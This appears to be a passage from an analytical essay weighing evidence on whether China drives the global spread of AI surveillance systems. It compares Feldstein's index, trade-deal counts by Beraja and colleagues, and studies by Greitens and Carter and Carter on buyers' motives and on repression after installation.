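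Somkiat Tangkitvanich, a Thai technology expert, was scornful of the idea of smart cities. A minister had boasted to him of one in Phuket and talked of giving tourists wristbands so that the authorities could track and help them, but Phuket got free wi-fi instead.

In February 2020 Feldstein met Tekleberhan Woldearegay in Addis Ababa. Tekleberhan is the former director of the Information Network Security Agency, which carries out most of Ethiopia's digital repression. Asked about Chinese influence, he said Americans always imagined the agency was secretly working with the Chinese, which was "a completely false perception". He said the agency had bought from Israel, Italy, Germany, the United States and China. "We were searching the best technologies from every part of the world," he said.

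These witnesses are self-interested. Officials don't like to admit that a foreign power chose their country's police equipment, and a former security chief has particular reason to deny having been anyone's client. An interior ministry official may also not know what Chinese salesmen offered another ministry or a city government. Their claims of independence are therefore weak evidence, though the purchases they mention can sometimes be checked.

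Feldstein checked Tekleberhan's account. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates spyware, had independently documented that Israeli, Italian and German firms supplied the Ethiopian government. This confirms that the agency bought from several countries, but it doesn't rule out Chinese influence over the agency. Feldstein reports that the Chinese company ZTE built most of the national telephone network, and that ZTE's chief executive boasted that no other country's network came from a single supplier. Feldstein thought ZTE's role had allowed China to shape the government's choices, including by providing the means for surveillance and censorship, but he considered it inaccurate to hold China responsible for Ethiopia's digital repression.

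Ethiopia is not among the 13 African countries where Feldstein found advanced surveillance. The interview helps explain how a repressive government buys spyware, but it is only indirectly relevant to camera networks and facial recognition.

### China's part in other forms of digital repression

In February 2020 Feldstein divided digital repression into six techniques and argued that China has outsized influence over the spread of only one, although people who speak of China exporting digital authoritarianism usually mean more than surveillance cameras.

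| Technique | China's role abroad, according to Feldstein in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | Outsized influence, through safe cities, facial recognition and data analysis |
| Censorship | A model for others, with training and some technology, but local laws matter more |
| Online manipulation and harassment | Few examples of China equipping other governments |
| Cyberattacks | Not a major exporter of hacking tools compared with liberal democracies |
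| Internet shutdowns | None that he could discern |
| Persecution of internet users | None that he could discern |

His example of censorship is Thailand, where the authorities silence critics mainly with libel and defamation laws. He cites a 2016 report on hacking tools by the campaign group Privacy International. Of the 528 companies it listed, 87 per cent were based in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and 75 per cent had headquarters in NATO countries. The report counted companies, not sales, so it can't show whose tools did the most damage.

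The table is good evidence against the claim that China is responsible for digital repression in general. It does little to settle who drives the spread of AI surveillance, because surveillance is the one technique for which Feldstein agrees that China's influence is exceptional.

### Spreading a technology without spreading a system

Feldstein's conclusion about Beijing's intentions draws partly on Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist then at Cornell University, whom he quotes. In War on the Rocks' *Understanding and Rolling Back Digital Authoritarianism*, Weiss argued that subsidising and selling this technology is "not the same as a dedicated effort to remake other countries". Demand for the technology and how governments use it depend more on local politics than on Chinese grand strategy. She interprets Xi Jinping's talk of a Chinese "solution" to mean that he wants to make the world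 safer for autocracy, not to convert others. Beijing cares more about its economic and security interests than about whether its partners hold fair elections.

Weiss also interprets the training seminars differently. She cites research by Maria Repnikova, who found that Chinese hosts were showing off their country's success more than teaching officials to copy its practices. Admiration for China also had limits. Tanzania had a Chinese-style cybersecurity law, but its newly elected president, John Magufuli, suspended a large Chinese-backed port project and called the terms "exploitative and awkward". Ecuador installed a Chinese monitoring system in 2011, and the administration that took office in 2017 began investigating how its predecessors had abused it.

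Weiss also warns against reading too much into what happens after a purchase. A government that buys surveillance technology may differ from one that considered it and declined, and it might have become just as repressive with older methods. The same caution applies to Feldstein's fieldwork in Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia. It can show why governments take up digital repression, but testing his four domestic factors would also require studying countries that had the chance and refused.

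Weiss accepts, however, that China's willingness to finance and build these systems has helped them spread widely. Even if Beijing lends purely to win contracts for its companies, it could still be the reason that a poor country has a safe city. Her argument is strong against the claim that China is exporting its political system, but it doesn't show how many governments would have bought the equipment without Chinese money.

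Kenya shows how demand and credit can work together. In 2013 gunmen from the Somali militant group al-Shabaab killed dozens of people at the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi. Jili writes that the attack exposed failures in the country's security and became the justification for expanding digital surveillance. Huawei's safe city offered live monitoring, facial recognition and a faster police response, and China Eximbank financed it with a soft loan. The government could also point to the cameras as proof that it was acting to prevent another attack.

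Jili thinks Chinese surveillance technology spreads largely because it looks like a quick and affordable answer to crime, terrorism and weak policing. But he also thinks a government may buy a system for a good reason and then use it to watch protests or reward favoured companies. In Kenya, he argues, the hurried loan weakened competition and transparency. Huawei and its Chinese backers offer finance, installation, training and maintenance together, which saves a government much of the trouble of comparing alternatives but makes it more dependent on China.

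On this account, the attack explains why Kenya wanted a surveillance system, while the loan helps explain why it chose Huawei's and could buy it quickly. Demand can also spread from one buyer to the next. Feldstein cites the scholar Akın Ünver, who suggests that when China supplies one country with cheap surveillance technology, its rivals may turn to the same suppliers to catch up. A sale financed by Chinese credit could therefore create demand among neighboring governments that had been neither offered loans nor lobbied.

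### Rules for every seller

Feldstein argues that the right policy depends on China's intent. A comprehensive Chinese plan to supply autocracies with surveillance technology would call for measures aimed at China. But if Beijing is mostly taking opportunities as they arise, restricting only Chinese companies will leave buyers free to turn to suppliers in other countries. Feldstein therefore wants restrictions that also cover suppliers in democracies, with penalties for companies that knowingly sell harmful products to repressive governments. He would also keep pressing Beijing over its exports and its surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet.

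Jili gives another reason to hold all sellers to the same rules. Many governments in poorer countries think American warnings about Chinese technology are motivated by geopolitics, and they notice that Western firms sell spyware. Washington would be more persuasive if it held its own companies to the standard it demands of Huawei.

In May 2020 Feldstein put three proposals to the congressional commission:

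- **An advisory body on responsible use.** Policymakers, experts and academics would hold public hearings and recommend rules for digital surveillance. The body could also advise on whether the United States properly vets sales of intelligence technology to governments that abuse human rights.
- **A digital rights fund.** The State Department bureau in which Feldstein had once served would support local activists and international groups that resist digital repression, and would pay for long-term research into which tactics work.
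- **A digital technology infrastructure fund.** The US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that invests abroad, would offer matching grants or cheap loans to make American bids more competitive for projects such as 5G networks and smart cities.

The last proposal fits poorly with the rest of his argument. Feldstein told the commission that matching China's subsidies was neither practical nor desirable, but he still wanted public money to lower the price of American bids. That makes sense if price and credit decide who wins a contract, but this is a supply-side explanation. If governments want surveillance for their own reasons, a cheaper American system would mostly change whose cameras they install. It would reduce abuse only if the loans came with conditions on how the police could use the cameras, and the proposal he outlined to Congress did not include any.

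## What trade data and installed systems show

Feldstein's index records whether a country has AI surveillance, but not how often it buys or which sellers it uses most. Beraja, Kao and colleagues later used his sources to count individual sales in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025). They found that Chinese companies sell to democracies and autocracies in fairly similar numbers, much as Feldstein had said, but that China accounts for a far larger share of what autocracies and weak democracies buy.

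### From a bibliography to 1,636 deals

The economists began with the 1,300 items in Feldstein's online library. Software extracted each item's text and identified the buyer's and seller's countries, the company, the year and any mention of a smart city. Research assistants checked the results and confirmed that 313 items described an international sale of AI. Some of the other 987 were background reading, and a police force's purchase from a domestic company would not count as an international sale, so these items were not necessarily mistakes.

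They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company in his report, which raised the total to 1,377 deals. A further search, using a financial database's list of 2,878 surveillance companies, brought the total to 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. To test the software, they read 206 items about Google that it had rejected and found only two missed deals.

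Chinese companies made 250 of these sales, about 15 per cent, and American companies made 215. For smart city systems alone, China had 158 deals and Germany came second with 124. The economists limited the rest of their analysis to the world's 100 largest economies, where China had 238 deals and the United States had 211. But the Chinese deals reached 83 countries and the American ones 57. A count of countries, like Feldstein's, makes China's lead look much bigger than a count of deals does.

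In the study, 84 per cent of the deals came from Feldstein's library or from searches on companies he had named, so it is not an independent check on his work. The long list from the financial database added only 259 deals, so he had evidently found most of the companies that publicise their foreign sales. Neither count can include sales that nobody announces.

Because many private buyers work as government subcontractors, the economists also counted sales to private companies, which Feldstein had tried to exclude. One of their examples is security equipment that Germany's Bosch supplied for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. They counted each deal once, whatever its size, and knew the price of only about 5 per cent of them. Among those, the median price was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for others.

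### China's share of what each group buys

Beraja and colleagues compared buyers using the Polity score, which rates political systems from −10 to 10. They classed countries scoring 7 or more as mature democracies and grouped the rest together.

| Average number of deals per country | Mature democracies (48) | Weak democracies and autocracies (52) |
|---|---|---|
| With all foreign sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
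| With Chinese sellers | 1.6 (9%) | 2.2 (26%) |
| With American sellers | 2.4 (13%) | 0.8 (9%) |
| Smart city deals with all foreign sellers | 14.7 | 6.4 |
| Smart city deals with Chinese sellers | 1.0 (7%) | 1.4 (22%) |

Feldstein was nearly right that China sells to both groups alike, since the averages are 1.6 and 2.2 Chinese deals. But Chinese companies make only 9 per cent of the sales to mature democracies, because those countries buy so much from elsewhere. The second group buys less than half as much in total, and China's share is 26 per cent. These shares are approximate, because the averages imply about 190 Chinese deals, while the economists report 238.

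The same table supports Feldstein's point that there are many sellers. Even in weak democracies and autocracies, about three deals in four went to companies outside China, and nearly two in three went to companies from neither China nor the United States.

Simple averages can mislead because rich countries buy more of everything and mature democracies tend to be richer, so the economists adjusted for the size of each economy and the distance between buyer and seller. They also compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, to distinguish a strength in surveillance from a general strength in exporting. They measured whether one country sold a technology to another at all.

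After these adjustments, China was 44.8 percentage points more likely than another exporter to have sold surveillance AI to a given country, but 2.6 points less likely to have sold it the other technologies. The economists measure China's comparative advantage as the difference, 47.4 points. The United States ranks second, more than ten points lower. The comparison is imperfect because the figures for the other technologies come from UN trade statistics, while those for surveillance AI come from company announcements and press reports.

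The economists applied the same method to buyers. Weak democracies and autocracies were 3.8 points less likely than mature democracies to import another advanced technology from a given country, but only 0.5 points less likely to import surveillance AI. Relative to other technologies, this is the lean towards surveillance that the economists describe, but the half-point gap is also consistent with Feldstein's view that type of government is a poor predictor of adoption.

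The buyer's type of government matters more when the seller is Chinese. Relative to its other exports, China was about 22 points more likely to have sold surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. That estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern.

Self-imposed limits on American sales don't seem to explain the difference. IBM, Microsoft and Google have published policies restricting such sales, but the earliest, Microsoft's, dates from 2018, and American companies already leaned towards mature democracies in deals before then. China's lean towards other countries was somewhat smaller in those years, at about 17 points, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no lean at all.

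### Buying in years of unrest

If governments buy surveillance systems to control opponents, they should buy more when opposition is strong. Beraja and colleagues tested this with a database of news reports that records protests and violence, as well as threats, investigations and expressions of disapproval. They compared each country with itself in other years.

When unrest in a weak democracy or autocracy rose by one standard deviation, a large increase, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China that year. The estimate is barely statistically significant in the versions with the most controls and not significant in the simplest one. Imports were no higher two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. The economists found a similar pattern for Chinese weapons, but not for mature democracies, American surveillance AI or China's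 other advanced technologies.

This is some of the best evidence for the demand-side explanation, because Beijing doesn't decide when other countries have protests. But annual figures can't show whether the unrest or the purchase came first within a year, and a large system can take many months to negotiate. A Chinese company or embassy might also approach a frightened government with an offer. The economists checked whether China gives more attention in general to countries in trouble, and found that its investment in infrastructure and construction did not rise with unrest.

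They write that Beijing may implicitly subsidise sales to weak democracies and autocracies as part of its foreign policy, but that their data "do not allow us to directly test for this". They did test whether Chinese aid explains the pattern, and found that countries that received more of it were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI. Controlling for aid left the 22-point lean almost unchanged.

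That result weakens the idea that Chinese aid in general leads to surveillance, but a country's total aid doesn't reliably show whether a state bank lent it money for cameras. The test would also miss the effect of subsidies to Chinese manufacturers, since they lower the price for every foreign buyer.

The economists suggest that the Chinese state also contributes to exports through domestic police contracts. Police forces in China bought facial recognition partly to suppress unrest, and the contracts gave companies access to government data, such as street camera footage, to train their software. Companies that won these contracts later became more likely to export. This is a supply-side cause that doesn't require a plan to spread surveillance abroad.

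### Crime, partnership and price

The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens built a separate dataset from company, government and media reports in four languages. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, Greitens (2020) counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance platforms since 2008. She defines a platform as a full safe city system with a command centre, so buying Hikvision cameras alone would not count.

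Her definition is stricter than Feldstein's, yet she found more countries than the 63 where he had recorded Chinese technology. His figure was probably too low, although some of the platforms she counted may not use AI. Huawei claimed to have safe city systems in over 100 countries but declined to give her a list. She thought the true number lay between Huawei's figure and the lower ones from Western think tanks.

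Greitens found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt the platforms, and so were countries of strategic importance to China. Like Feldstein, she found little correlation between adoption and how democratic a country was. Her report doesn't give the underlying estimates, so readers can't tell from it whether crime or strategic importance mattered more.

Greitens's later work gives more weight to relations with Beijing. In *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, Greitens (2025) told a US congressional commission that a country's strategic partnership with China was the strongest predictor of whether it had received Chinese surveillance technology. This finding, from a working paper with Edward Goldring, is harder to reconcile with a purely commercial account of the exports than anything in Feldstein's index. But both governments must agree to a partnership,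 so the partnership may partly reflect what the buyer wants. Greitens also said that some countries turn to China because they genuinely want to reduce violent crime and Chinese help is quick, affordable and relevant.

Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, studied 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They concluded that these transfers were "driven chiefly by demand". Countries with large populations and low incomes received more, as did countries that already received Chinese aid. They found no difference by type of government once they allowed for other factors.

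They count as demand much that others would call supply. They think poorer countries choose Huawei because it is cheap, and they attribute its low prices partly to Chinese state subsidies. Their data come from AidData's records of Chinese development finance, which largely leave out systems that governments paid for themselves. The study can show which countries received Chinese-backed projects, but not how many would have bought the equipment without that backing.

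More recent figures from Africa show how much spending a count of deals can leave out. Researchers from the African Digital Rights Network studied 11 countries, including Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, and found that governments had spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car-tracking systems, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The true total is higher, because two countries provided no figures and the other nine gave incomplete ones. Nigeria alone spent more than $470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). That is about 20 times the median price in the economists' data.

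Purchases have continued. Guinea signed a $56 million agreement in March 2026, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication. The African Digital Rights Network set out to study Chinese systems, so its total can't show how much African governments spent with other sellers.

### Crime and repression after installation

Buyers usually say they want to reduce crime, but there is little evidence on whether the systems do. In 2020 Greitens called rigorous research on their effects outside China "thin to nonexistent". Companies cited falling crime in Kenya and Ecuador in their marketing, but the falls may have had other causes, and a company will naturally advertise the cities where crime fell.

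During Xi Jinping's visit in November 2018, the Philippine government agreed to a 12,000-camera system from Huawei and a Chinese construction company, with targets of reducing crime by 15 per cent and improving police response times by 25 per cent. A China Eximbank loan was to cover 94 per cent of the roughly $400 million cost. Philippine senators objected on privacy and security grounds, and the interior secretary replied that Filipinos would handle all the data. Even if crime had fallen by 15 per cent, someone would have needed to compare the covered areas with similar areas without the system to know whether the cameras were responsible.

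Greitens points out that a system can both reduce crime and help a government repress its opponents. In 2020 Feldstein judged that safe cities were not a main tool of repression in Africa. But Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the 2026 study of 11 African countries, told CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, that governments use the systems to watch critics and consolidate their control (*African Governments Are Using "smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, 2026). Feldstein and Wakabi could both be right, since a government can monitor dissent with cameras while relying mainly on arrests, restrictive laws or phone interception to suppress it.

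The strongest statistical evidence of harm concerns telecommunications. Carter and Carter compared repression in each country that received Huawei technology with an estimate of how it would have developed without the technology, based on countries that had received none. In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each increased by 20 to 25 per cent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online content rose by about 10 per cent of that gap. Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect in democracies, though those with weaker courts, media and civil society had less protection.

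The measures of repression come from expert ratings, and experts might assume the worst about any country close to China. Carter and Carter checked for this bias and found that Chinese aid and weapons had no similar effect on the ratings. Their result counts against Feldstein's 2020 judgement that China had no discernible part in internet shutdowns abroad. They mention one possible mechanism, network equipment that inspects and blocks internet traffic. Other researchers have documented such equipment from Huawei in 72 countries, at least 18 of which used it for censorship.

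But communications projects made up about 90 per cent of the value of these transfers, and all four measures concern the internet, so the study is only weak evidence about street cameras. Carter and Carter expect safe cities to facilitate repression more than, say, computer training for students, but they lacked the contract details to test this.

Beraja and colleagues found that weak democracies and autocracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw a greater decline in the quality of their elections. The economists don't claim that the technology caused the decline, and think the imports and the decline may both result from a government's effort to tighten control. Imports of American surveillance AI during unrest were associated with a decline of similar size, though that estimate is less certain.

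They also compared how many of these countries later became consolidated democracies. Only one of the 21 countries with above-median imports during unrest did, compared with five of the 23 with lower imports. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large nearly one time in five.
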